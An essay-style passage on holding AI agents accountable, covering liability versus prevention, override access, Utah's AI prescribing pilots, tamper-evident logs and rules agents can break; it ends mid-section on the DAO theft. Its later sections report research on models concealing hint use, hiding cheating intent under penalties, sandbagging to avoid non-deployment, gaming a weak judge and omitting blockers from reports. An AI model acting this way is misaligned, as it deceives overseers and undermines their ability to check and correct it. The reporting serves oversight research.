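
A hospital can answer for everything its staff and software do and still be unable to repair the harm. It may have too little money to pay the damages, and a dead patient gains nothing from an explanation. On this view, the prospect of having to answer for an act later may leave an agent free, but it is sometimes too weak a safeguard, and somebody has to prevent the act instead.

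### Four conditions

The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a working paper that appeared in a journal the following year, compared two ways of controlling dangerous activities. One is liability, a duty to pay for harm once it has happened. The other is a safety standard that a party must meet before it starts. Shavell calls such standards "regulation", but they are closer to regimentation, because he assumes that nobody can carry on the activity without meeting them. He identified four conditions that determine which method works better:

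1. whether the party or the public authority knows more about the risk;
2. whether the party could pay in full for the harm it might do;
3. whether anyone would sue it;
4. how much each method costs to run.

People often know more than officials about the risks of what they do, which is a reason to rely on liability. A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives the example of a man who chops down a tree in his backyard and knows much better than any official whether it might hit his neighbour's garage. But an authority with medical experts may know more than a factory owner about what a chemical does to people's lungs. Liability also tends to cost less to run, since courts have work to do only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit careful and careless firms alike.

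The other two conditions favour safety standards. A hotel fire or a collapsing dam can do far more damage than the owner can pay for. A person with lung cancer may be unable to show whether the cause was the workplace, X-rays or neither. Pollution can also harm many people, each too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

Liability also requires somebody who did wrong, or at least somebody whose act caused the harm. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Chopra and Singh noted in 2014 that investigators had found no firm in breach of any rule and had blamed a complex pattern of trading. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating futures prices, and prosecutors linked his trading to the crash. How much he contributed is disputed, and his plea came six years after the crash, too late to protect anybody who had sold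 at the bottom. Exchanges now automatically pause trading in a share if its price moves too far too fast, without first having to establish who is to blame.

### A precaution that does not pay

Shavell's model shows how the second and third conditions weaken the incentive to be careful. A party spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident. If an accident causes harm h, the party is held liable with probability q, and it can pay no more than its assets, y. It therefore chooses x to minimise

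x + p(x) · q · min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The cost to society as a whole is x + p(x) · h. The two formulas agree only if liability is certain and the party can pay for everything.

Suppose a precaution costs 100,000 and cuts the chance of a harm of 10 million from 5% to 1%. It is well worth taking, because it prevents an expected 0.04 × 10 million = 400,000 of harm. But an agent with assets of 1 million and a 50% chance of being held liable would reduce its own expected payment by only 0.04 × 0.5 × 1 million = 20,000, so it will not take the precaution if it cares only about money.

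| Assets | Chance of being held liable | Expected payment the precaution saves | Does the agent take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | 20,000 | No |
| 1 million | 100% | 40,000 | No |
| 10 million | 50% | 200,000 | Yes |
| 10 million | 100% | 400,000 | Yes |

An agent that can cover the full harm and is certain to be held liable saves as much from the precaution as society does, so it takes the precaution. In this example, lack of money weakens the incentive more than the chance of escaping liability does. Even if liability were certain, the agent would need 2.5 million in assets for the precaution to be worth its cost, and at a 50% chance of liability it would need 5 million. Making the agent pay only if it was careless hardly helps. Taking the precaution would then free it from all liability, but the poorer agent's saving would rise only from 20,000 to 25,000.

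Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that earlier work did not separate the effects of these two failures, which they call the "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" problems. The distinction matters for the remedy. If courts catch only half of those who cause harm, doubling the damages will make a rich agent as careful as if it were always caught, but it will not make an agent more careful if that agent already stands to lose all it has.

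A law could instead require anyone who engages in the activity to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such requirements can improve the incentive to take care, but may shut out people with little money whose activity would have been worthwhile. Insurance works best if the insurer can see how careful its customers are, because customers have less reason to take care if the insurer pays whatever happens.

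The model includes only money, but a person may also take the precaution to avoid having to tell a victim's family that they skipped it. The experiments on people who expected to justify themselves suggest that expecting even a mildly awkward conversation changes what people do. Software has no such feelings unless its designer supplies a substitute, so the model may fit a program run by a company with little money better than it fits a nurse.

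### Using both

Shavell concluded that a mixture is usually best. In his numerical example, parties could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the authority cannot tell how much each could cause. If it relies on a standard alone, its best option is to require everybody to spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for the safest parties and too little for the most dangerous.

Adding liability lowers the best standard to $70 if each party has $80,000 and faces a 90% chance of a lawsuit, and all but the safest parties then choose to spend more than that. If each has $60,000 and faces a 50% chance, liability is too weak to add anything, and the best standard returns to $86.12. An authority can therefore leave people more freedom beforehand if it can rely on making them answer afterwards.

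A standard set in advance can also make people bolder. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that because courts make mistakes, even a careful firm may be held liable, and so may decide not to enter a useful line of business. If meeting a published standard reduces or removes its liability, the firm can better judge its legal risk before it starts. A hospital might find it easier to try a new treatment under a strict protocol than to have a judge decide afterwards whether the treatment was reasonable.

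### Harm that nothing repairs

In Shavell's model, every harm has a price. This is close to the truth for a burnt warehouse, which its owner can rebuild with the damages, but much less true of a death. After a patient's death, a hospital can still compensate the family and change its procedures, but it cannot correct the original failure, which Cranefield and Oren also list as a remedy.

The threat of a hearing can still deter irreversible harms, because it influences the agent before the harm occurs. Irreversibility matters when deterrence fails. Even the agent with full assets, which takes the precaution, causes the harm 1% of the time. If the harm is a burnt warehouse, the hearing can remedy most of it. If the harm is a death, the hearing can only prevent the next one, and some mistakes are so large that there may be no later chance to prevent another.

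A harm can be irreversible even if it costs little money. If an agent posts a patient's diagnosis online, the patient may lose no income, but nobody can make the people who read it forget it. Whether an act is reversible can also depend on things the agent does not control. Deleting a database does little harm if it was backed up an hour ago, but is disastrous if there is no other copy. Designers can therefore sometimes make an act reversible instead of choosing between blocking and allowing it, for example by keeping backups or holding each outgoing payment for an hour before it leaves the bank. The agent can still act freely, and the account-taker has time to ask about the act.

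*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) reports interviews with ten specialists and a survey of 370 executives who make decisions about governing AI. Some of the specialists feared that agents with permission to change or delete data could do irreversible damage, and one insisted that a human must approve any change an agent makes to machinery settings. In the survey, 80.2% rated automatic safeguards that block agents from violating policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. The executives evidently want both prevention and a record to examine afterwards. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance tools, and a survey of worries does not show how often agents cause such damage.

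Failing to act can be irreversible too. A patient can die because the drug cabinet was locked, just as a patient can die from being given the wrong drug. The case for prevention is therefore strongest when the act can wait. An administrator who wants to delete an old database loses very little by waiting for a colleague's approval, since the database will still be there tomorrow. The approval has to come before the deletion, because afterwards the colleague has nothing left to decide.

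### Machines that stop at the rule

Some AI developers and lawmakers have chosen prevention over later explanation, at least for part of what AI systems do. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, intended to guide the development of its own models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The approach follows from the company's aim, stated in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, of building AI "within limits" instead of an unbounded entity "with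 high degrees of autonomy".

Suppose a hospital needs a part to repair a broken ventilator, but its purchasing agent may buy only from approved suppliers, and the only firm with the part in stock is not on the list. Chopra and Singh would let the agent buy the part and have the hospital answer for it. Under Microsoft's draft, the agent would report that it could not complete the order. A manager can then read the report and make an exception by approving the supplier, but the ventilator stays broken until a person does this.

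The draft rule is still only a norm, and a trained model may be able to work around a norm that its developer taught it to respect. Vaid's agents also had instructions to stop and explain, but most of those that had seen a cheat get accepted still cheated. A hospital that must be certain its agent never buys from an unapproved supplier has to make its payment system reject such orders.

According to TechInformed's *Anthropic unveils new constitution to guide Claude's behaviour*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead keeps "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behaviour. It otherwise wants Claude to understand the reasons for its rules, so that it can use good judgment in novel situations. Most of Claude's conduct is therefore closer to the nurse's, but a few acts are set apart in advance, and this approach depends on which acts those are.

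Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. For most systems, the article requires that people be able to intervene, but not that anyone approve each decision beforehand. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the Act allows some exceptions for police, border and asylum work.

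The Act originally scheduled these duties for August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover.

The power to intervene prevents harm only if the overseer notices the problem in time. A recruiter who sees a program's ranking of applicants has days to question it. Someone supervising a trading program that places thousands of orders a second has almost no chance of stopping a particular order, so either the program has an automatic limit or its actions can only be judged afterwards.

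### Breaking the glass

Blocking stops good exceptions along with bad acts, as the nurse's locked cabinet did. Chopra and Singh object even to a program that turns down requests once a resource reaches its capacity, because the next request might matter more than those already granted.

This is Shavell's first condition in another form. Whoever writes a block must decide every case in advance, and the person on the spot often knows something the writer didn't. The authority Shavell describes made the safest parties spend too much for the same reason.

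In *Optimistic Security* (1999), the computer scientist Dean Povey proposed a compromise in which users may exceed their normal access rights when they believe they need to, and administrators enforce the rules afterwards. The system is based on the assumption that most such requests are legitimate. It records who did what, and administrators look for misuse, undo its effects where they can and deal with whoever was responsible. Chopra and Singh mention a related scheme by Chen and colleagues, in which a user may violate an access policy when necessary if a responsible party accepts an obligation to clean up afterwards.

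Hospitals use a version of this called "break-glass" access, after the pane that covers a fire alarm. When a doctor tries to open the record of a patient outside her care, the system refuses. If the patient has just arrived unconscious, she can override the refusal, usually by confirming that it is an emergency and giving a reason. The system then opens the record, logs the access and may alert the hospital's privacy staff, who can question her later. She can still do everything she could have done without the refusal, but not by accident or without leaving a trace. A curious employee who tries to look up a neighbour's diagnosis also learns, before he sees it, that he will have to explain himself.

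Povey's method protects the accuracy of information better than its secrecy, because administrators can undo a change to a record but cannot make someone forget what they have read. It also works only while overrides are rare. If the normal rules are so tight that doctors need the override every day, reviewers will stop reading the reasons and doctors will stop giving real ones. Frequent overrides are then a sign that the rules are wrong, and the hospital should widen normal access before it disciplines anybody.

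A doctor hesitates to use an emergency override partly because she would be embarrassed to explain a bad reason. That embarrassment doesn't restrain a software agent, which can write plausible reasons thousands of times an hour. A hospital that gives an agent an override should probably limit how often the agent can use it, and name an employee who receives each alert and must answer for leaving the agent running.

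### From approval to review in Utah

Utah is testing a system in which review afterwards gradually replaces approval beforehand. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and an industry's regulator can together adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* page. In October 2026 the state began a pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI issues initial acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit.

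Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after they are made. After that, a physician checks a sample every week. Throughout the pilot, the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

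The list permanently blocks the AI from drugs that could do serious harm, so a doctor can correct most of the mistakes it can still make. The physician's approval is a temporary block, needed only until the company has enough evidence to do without it.

A hundred patients provide little evidence. If the AI made a dangerous error in 3% of cases, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 100, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. An error that affects one patient in a thousand would probably not appear before the 500th. The early stages can show that the AI is not often wrong, but the short list has to guard against rare disasters.

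In another Utah pilot, a company called Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* sets out the results the company needs to move between stages of review. Physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and the company advances only if they agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and agreement must exceed 99% before the company moves to random monthly samples. The AI must also pass a patient to a human clinician at once if it detects dangers such as signs of suicidal thoughts, or if the patient asks. A physician's agreement doesn't prove that a decision was right, but a company that must meet these thresholds to advance has a reason to fix its errors early.

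Parts of Nolla's twelve-month contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy address Shavell's second and third conditions. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to have the financial resources to use the technology responsibly. It also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Patients whom the AI physically harms can still sue under any law that the state has not expressly waived. The financial requirement is looser than requiring Nolla to be able to pay for the worst harm its service could do, but the difference is probably small for skin creams.

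Some people in Utah doubt that supervised pilots of this kind are safe enough. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about an earlier pilot with the company Doctronic. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

### Which acts to block

Shavell's conditions, together with irreversibility and the need for exceptions, suggest a test that a designer can apply to one act at a time:

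1. Could the act ever be justified? If not, block it and provide no override.
2. If the act turned out to be wrong, would somebody find out, and could the party responsible repair the harm or pay for it? If so, leave the act open and ask about it afterwards.
3. If not, could the act wait for a person to approve it? If it could, block it until someone does. If it could not, provide an override that alerts a reviewer at once.

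| Act | Ever justified? | Would harm come to light and be made good? | Could it wait? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a meeting at nine in the morning | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Leave open |
| Deleting the only copy of a hospital's old records | Yes | No | Yes | Approval first |
| Opening the record of an unconscious patient | Yes | No | No | Override and review |
| An agent altering the log of its own actions | No | No | Not needed | Block |

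Whether an act needs approval can change over time. A new prescribing program needs approval because nobody yet knows how often it goes wrong or whether patients would notice. After several hundred reviewed cases, a designer may be able to let it act without approval. The case for requiring approval grows stronger if a company loses most of its money, even if its software is as good as before.

The designer may also answer the third question wrongly, since an act that seems able to wait may turn out to be urgent. If one use could do only limited harm, as with a single patient's record, allowing an override is the safer mistake. If one use could destroy every record in the hospital, requiring approval is safer, and the hospital should keep someone who can authorize it on duty at night.

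The act in the last row of the table, an agent rewriting its own log, needs the firmest block. A designer who leaves other acts open relies on somebody being able to find out later what happened, and an agent that can rewrite its log can make that impossible.

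## Whether the account can be believed

A log that an agent cannot alter may still contain false entries or leave out what somebody wants to know. Anyone who lets agents act first and answer afterwards needs answers that are true and detailed enough to judge the agents' actions.

### What a trace is for

An agent's trace, as Cranefield and Oren define it, has four parts, and their earthquake story shows why each one matters. When the supply robot took its detour without asking for a mapping flight, its trace might have read:

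| Part of the trace | Entry |
|---|---|
| State of the world | A rescue robot is using the direct route. The mission's priority is above 5. The map is two hours old. |
| Options | Take the detour now, or request a mapping flight first. |
| Reason | The norm allows a flight only if the priority is above 5 and the map is at least a day old. |
| Result | The robot met an unmapped obstacle and arrived several hours late. |

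The operator could correct the norm only because the robot could state it. If the trace had contained only the route and arrival time, the operator might have blamed the robot's driving.

An agent has to decide what to record before it knows what anyone will ask. Cranefield and Oren think there may be no provably correct choice. The account-giver and the account-taker may disagree about what is relevant, and something outside the agent's control, such as the temperature around a drone's battery, may turn out to matter later. But an agent that records everything and works for several people at once could reveal one person's affairs while explaining itself to another. Cranefield and Oren suggest that an organisation's norms may have to determine what an agent records.

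Giving an account takes more than handing over the whole trace, which may run to thousands of steps that a human account-taker is unlikely to have the skill and time to analyse. Somebody has to pick out what bears on the question, usually the account-giver, who can add detail as the questioning goes on. But whoever picks out the relevant parts can also leave out the embarrassing ones, so the account-taker needs to check that the account agrees with the trace and that the trace agrees with what happened.

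### Blaming all of the guilty and only the guilty

The computer scientists Simon Kramer and Andrey Rybalchenko set a standard for this kind of checking, which Baldoni and colleagues adopted in 2016. An accountability system is sound if it blames only those at fault, and complete if it blames all of them.

Suppose three of a ward's ten nurses took drugs without a prescription. The hospital's verdict is sound if it blames only nurses who took drugs, and complete if it blames all three of them. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because the hospital can guarantee soundness by blaming nobody or completeness by blaming all ten.

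Baldoni and colleagues also describe completeness as the ability to prove that an agent acted correctly. This is a different requirement, because a hospital that fails to prove a nurse's guilt has not proved her innocence. *Logic of Negation-Complete Interactive Proofs (Formal Theory of Epistemic Deciders)* (2012) requires the log to be strong enough to prove, for each agent, either that it behaved correctly or that it did not, a standard that few real logs meet.

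### How PeerReview catches a cheat

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that produces strong evidence about computers whose owners don't trust one another. In one example, computer B has ten units of storage to lend and may grant a request only if it has enough left. Suppose B grants eight units to computer A and then, while A still holds them, five to computer C. Neither A nor C can tell that B has lent too much, because each grant would have been allowed on its own. B could even keep two logs, one for A's messages and one for C's, and each would show correct behaviour.

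In PeerReview, every computer signs its messages with a secret key tied to its identity, so B cannot later deny having sent the two grants. With each message, the sender also signs a statement of what its log contains up to that point, and the receiver returns a similar statement with its acknowledgment. A and B then each have proof that the other has logged the exchange.

These statements are short because the log is a chain of hashes. A hash function, H, turns any data into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find two pieces of data with the same one. The hash of entry k is

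hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ)),

where sₖ is the entry's number, tₖ its type and cₖ its content, and ‖ joins the pieces together. Since each hash depends on the one before, changing an old entry changes every later hash. If B rewrites its log, the hashes no longer match those it has already signed and sent to others.

Several other computers, acting as B's witnesses, then expose the double log. A and C forward B's signed statements to the witnesses, which ask B for every entry between the earliest statement and the latest. A single chain cannot contain the hashes from both of B's logs, so B cannot return entries that match all the statements it signed.

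If B instead kept a single truthful log, a witness would catch it by replay. The witness runs its own copy of the software that B should be running, feeds in the inputs from B's log and compares the outputs with those in the log. The correct software would have made C wait until A released its storage, but B's log shows that B granted C's request before then. Because B signed the log, anyone else can repeat the check.

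B may also refuse to hand over its log. The witnesses cannot tell whether B is guilty or has a bad connection, so they mark it as suspected until it answers. In the meantime, other computers can refuse to deal with it.

### What PeerReview guarantees

PeerReview is sound, in that it never produces proof that a correct computer is faulty, and any suspicion of one eventually lifts. Its completeness is more limited. If a fault affects a correct computer, the others will eventually expose or permanently suspect at least one faulty computer involved, but this may be one that hid the evidence rather than the one where the fault began. A fault may never be detected if it affects only faulty computers and they don't report it.

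These guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- Messages get through eventually if the sender keeps trying.
- Nobody can forge a signature or find two entries with the same hash.
- Every witness has a copy of the correct software, which always produces the same outputs from the same inputs.
- Every faulty computer has at least one honest witness.

In a network of 1,000 computers, up to 10% of them faulty, each computer needs 100 witnesses to guarantee that at least one is honest. With five witnesses picked at random, the chance that all five are faulty is about 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so the chance that this happens to at least one of the 1,000 computers is about 1%. Accepting a small risk like this allows PeerReview to run on larger networks. If it has to catch every fault, its message traffic grows with the square of the number of computers, which limits it to networks of a few hundred.

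Even an honest witness may skip the work of checking. PeerReview does not handle such selfish members well, so Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2014) designed *FullReview* as an alternative for networks that have them.

Replay would have other limits even if every witness were perfect. If a weather station reports a light breeze as a gale, replay shows only that its software handled the word "gale" correctly. Replay also can't catch someone who follows a rule exactly but defeats its purpose. If a storage-sharing program lets users choose how much to contribute, users who contribute nothing will pass every check.

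A similar problem would arise if a witness replayed an AI agent. The operator would have to save the exact version of the model and the random numbers that helped to choose each word. A matching replay would then prove that the operator had used the model it claimed to use. But the witness would be checking the model against a copy of itself, so a model that tended to cheat would pass, because the copy would cheat in the same way. To judge the agent's conduct, the account-taker needs a separate norm and some idea of why the agent acted as it did.

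### Whether a model gives its real reasons

The obvious place to look for the reasons behind an AI agent's decision is its chain of thought, the text that a language model writes while working towards an answer. This text may leave out things that the answer depends on, but specialists interviewed by Elsayed and Jones often found records that include it more useful than logs of inputs and outputs.

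*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025) put hints in multiple-choice questions and tested whether models that followed a hint acknowledged it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so detail in an explanation isn't evidence of candor. When training by reward led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

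Young then ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint influenced an answer, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged it 39.7% of the time, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9%, the highest. These rates depend on how researchers classify the text. Three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

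In a companion paper, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the chain of thought with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a model had picked the wrong answer suggested by a hint:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and final answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

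OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the extreme case, mentioning the hint in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 final answers. The kind of hint also mattered. Models that followed a professor's supposed opinion usually mentioned it in both the chain of thought and the final answer. When the hint was information they should not have had, such as a leaked answer, they mentioned it only in the chain of thought in 62.7% of cases.

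Young's method probably exaggerates the gap. Young counted a mention wherever certain keywords appeared, and accidental matches are more likely in a chain of thought because it is usually much longer than the answer. Some models may also have reached the wrong answer without relying on the hint. Even so, someone who holds a model to account by reading only its final answer is likely to miss a good deal, and reading the chain of thought as well doesn't show that whatever it leaves out had no influence.

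Developers can damage this evidence by penalising what it reveals. Vaid describes experiments by Baker and colleagues in which penalising models for signs of cheating in their written reasoning taught them to hide their intention. A model that appears to behave better may also give less reliable evidence. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model's chain of thought as harder to monitor. If the monitoring system relied on the chain of thought, this could explain part of the drop in flags.

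### A separate reward for admitting it

People who expect to be punished for admitting something have a reason to keep quiet. A model in training is in a similar position if an honest report lowers its score. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method that avoids this.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have satisfied, assesses, with evidence, whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgments. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. If the model cheats and then admits it, it keeps any reward it gained by cheating and earns more for the admission.

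The model could try to fool the confession's judge too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually easier. In their example, a model facing a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating has the higher expected reward. Suppose a false confession would also fool its judge half the time, while a confession showing exactly how the model cheated would be accepted nine times out of ten. The average reward for the confession is then 0.9 if the model is honest and 0.5 if it lies.

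One experiment supports this argument. The researchers set tasks such as writing a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words, and deliberately used a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that were not 12 words long, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but the confessions became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

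Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports a 4.4% probability that the model broke an instruction and did not confess. As worded, this is a share of all answers, not of violations. If, hypothetically, the model broke instructions in 30% of its answers, it would have left about 15% of its violations unconfessed. OpenAI says most of these failures came from confusion, such as the model not realising it had made a mistake. A confession is therefore better evidence about deliberate shortcuts than about honest errors.

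Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to say plainly that it had failed to follow an instruction. The exception was a test of "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly), in which the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit.

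Confessions also work much better when the model admits a fault than when it denies one. A judge can easily check a model's claim that it faked a word count. If the model reports that it did nothing wrong, the judge has to search the whole answer for faults, which confessions were supposed to make easier. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly to the questions it is asked, but not to "questions we did not know to ask for". A chain of thought isn't limited to set questions, so it may reveal problems nobody thought of. In many of their comparisons, monitors did better with the chain of thought than with confessions, although those tests measured the influence of hints and similar factors more than wrongdoing.

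Employers could hardly copy this scheme, because staff would probably steal more if they could keep whatever they admitted to stealing. Even for models, OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it. Someone still has to read the confessions and change the rules, the training or the agent's permissions.

### Records that the agent does not write

Recent models still leave important things out of their reports. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the two new models did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two tests of whether they mention what blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section on "blocker deception".

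A model could also exaggerate its successes. For example, it might try to invent a training method as good as the best human one and report success when its method achieves only a tenth of the human method's gain.

An account-taker can catch errors like these by checking the report against something the model did not write, such as the list of files or the measured gain. The specialists Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted records of who was using an agent, how the agent had proved its identity and what permissions it had at the time. The surrounding system can log all of this without relying on the agent.

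Such records are only as independent as the system that keeps them. *ADF-EA* (2026), a design for checking whether agents have completed their tasks, proves its guarantees on the assumption that an agent's output cannot overwrite the trusted record. It also assumes that every relevant action passes through the system. If a purchasing agent could bypass the hospital's payment system by ordering supplies from an ordinary email account, the payment records would be accurate but would miss those orders.

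Reasons are harder to check, but software can be tested in a way that people can't. Suppose the purchasing agent says it chose a supplier because it was the cheapest. The payment system shows what the agent bought, and a saved copy of its inputs shows the prices it saw, but neither shows whether price decided the choice. To test this, the hospital can give an exact copy of the agent the same case with that supplier's price raised above its rivals', and run it several times because a model's choices can vary. If the copy keeps choosing the same supplier, price was not the main reason. In the hint experiments, researchers likewise change the hint and see whether the model's answer changes, whatever the model writes about the hint.

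To run this test, the hospital must suspect some other influence, or at least doubt the stated one. The agent's own chain of thought may be the best source of suspicions, even if it is unreliable as proof. The hospital must also have saved the right version of the agent and everything the agent saw. It can't run this test on a nurse, so it must rely on her notes, her colleagues and how well her explanation fits the known facts.

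When there is no trace at all, PeerReview's treatment of silent computers is a sensible model. The hospital cannot prove that the agent did anything wrong, but it can withhold further work from the agent until somebody produces the trace or explains why it is missing. If a norm requires the operator to keep traces, losing one is itself a breach, and the operator owes an account of it even if the agent's purchases were all in order.

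## Writing rules that an agent is able to break

A complete and honest trace can show what an agent did, but judging whether the agent should have done it requires a rule. If the agent is to answer for breaking that rule, somebody has to state it before the agent acts. A designer who wants agents to be both free and answerable therefore has to write the rules down and leave the agents able to break them, except for the few acts that a system has to block.

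### The parts of a rule

Chopra and Singh give such rules a standard form, which they call an accountability requirement. It has five parts:

- an account-giver;
- an account-taker;
- an organisation within which the rule applies;
- a triggering condition, which brings the rule into force;
- an expected result.

In the meeting example, the organisation is the employer of both the organiser and the invitee. Accepting the invitation is the triggering condition, and attending is the expected result. The organisation makes the rule legitimate and may also hear complaints about breaches. It can be an account-giver itself, so employees can complain about their employer.

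The form doesn't specify how the account-giver should produce the result. Chopra and Singh argue that anything less strict than these requirements would be unsound, and anything stricter would tie the parties' systems together too tightly. For instance, a buyer who cares only about when goods arrive has no reason to name the courier. If the contract names one anyway, the seller loses a choice and has to answer for something that doesn't matter to the buyer.

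### Who answers for each kind of rule

Chopra and Singh distinguish five kinds of requirement:

| Kind | Meaning | Who answers to whom | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical commitment | A promise to bring something about | The party that promises answers to the party it promised | A seller offers to deliver goods for a stated payment |
| Dialectical commitment | A claim that something is true | The party that makes the claim answers to the party it made it to | A seller states that it owns the goods |
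| Prohibition | A ban on doing something | The party under the ban answers to the party that imposed it | An employer forbids an employee to reveal confidential information |
| Authorisation | Permission to do something | The party that gives permission answers to the party that receives it | A factory owner lets a client visit a restricted site |
| Power | The ability to change what parties owe each other | The party that grants the power answers to the party that holds it | A manufacturer lets a buyer cancel an order by giving notice |

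Dialectical commitments make people answerable for what they say. In some hospitals, a nurse who calls a "Code Blue" vouches that a patient is in cardiac arrest. Chopra and Singh even treat calling a meeting as a claim that the meeting has a useful purpose, and the organiser answers to the employer for that claim.

The person who grants an authorisation has to answer for whether it is honoured, although one might expect the person with permission to answer for how they use it. If the client arrives at the factory and a guard turns them away, the client can complain and the owner has to explain. If the owner wants the client to answer for their conduct inside, the owner has to add a prohibition, for example on taking photographs.

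Powers work like authorisations, but they change norms instead of giving access to things. A radiologist might empower a junior colleague to issue diagnoses after routine examinations, but not when somebody suspects a tumour. Within that limit, the colleague issues a diagnosis by declaring it.

*Custard* (Chopra and Singh, 2016) presents a computer language for writing these rules. It adopts the convention that nobody can violate an authorisation or a power. For authorisations, it assumes that access-control software lets in everyone who has permission. This simplifies the language but conflicts with the idea that the client at the factory gate has a complaint. Software fails, and a company can deliberately block someone it has authorised.

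Their own example suggests a remedy. A company runs an online vault for health records, and patients can allow other companies to see their data. The vault company commits to each patient to authorise, within a day, any company the patient names. If it refuses, it violates that commitment, and the patient can ask why. A designer who uses Custard should check that a commitment like this backs every important authorisation or power, because otherwise the software will never report a breach.

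### A contract that acts and a contract that judges

A smart contract carries out an agreement by itself, whereas a compact only provides a standard for judging whether the parties have kept their agreement. Singh and Chopra (2020), in *Computational Governance and Violable Contracts for Blockchain Applications*, still use smart contracts to check events before they go on the ledger and to compare the recorded events with the compact. The parties keep as much control as they have under a written contract.

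Compacts can also cover events outside the ledger, which a smart contract cannot control. Singh and Chopra imagine a holiday flat where guests may not smoke or have anyone over 12 stay overnight. No program can stop a guest from lighting a cigarette, but the rental agency can install a smoke detector and record its alarms. But a deep fryer may set off the detector, and guests who have to go to hospital may hire a babysitter to stay the night with their children. In both cases the software would report a violation, and the guests would have a good answer. If a smart contract kept their deposit at the first alarm, they would lose the money before they could give that answer.

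### The theft from the DAO

Singh and Chopra's main evidence against smart contracts is the 2016 theft from the DAO, a venture fund on the Ethereum blockchain. The fund had raised more than $150 million a month earlier, according to Fortune (2016). A function called "split" let investors move their share of the fund's currency, ether, into a new fund.

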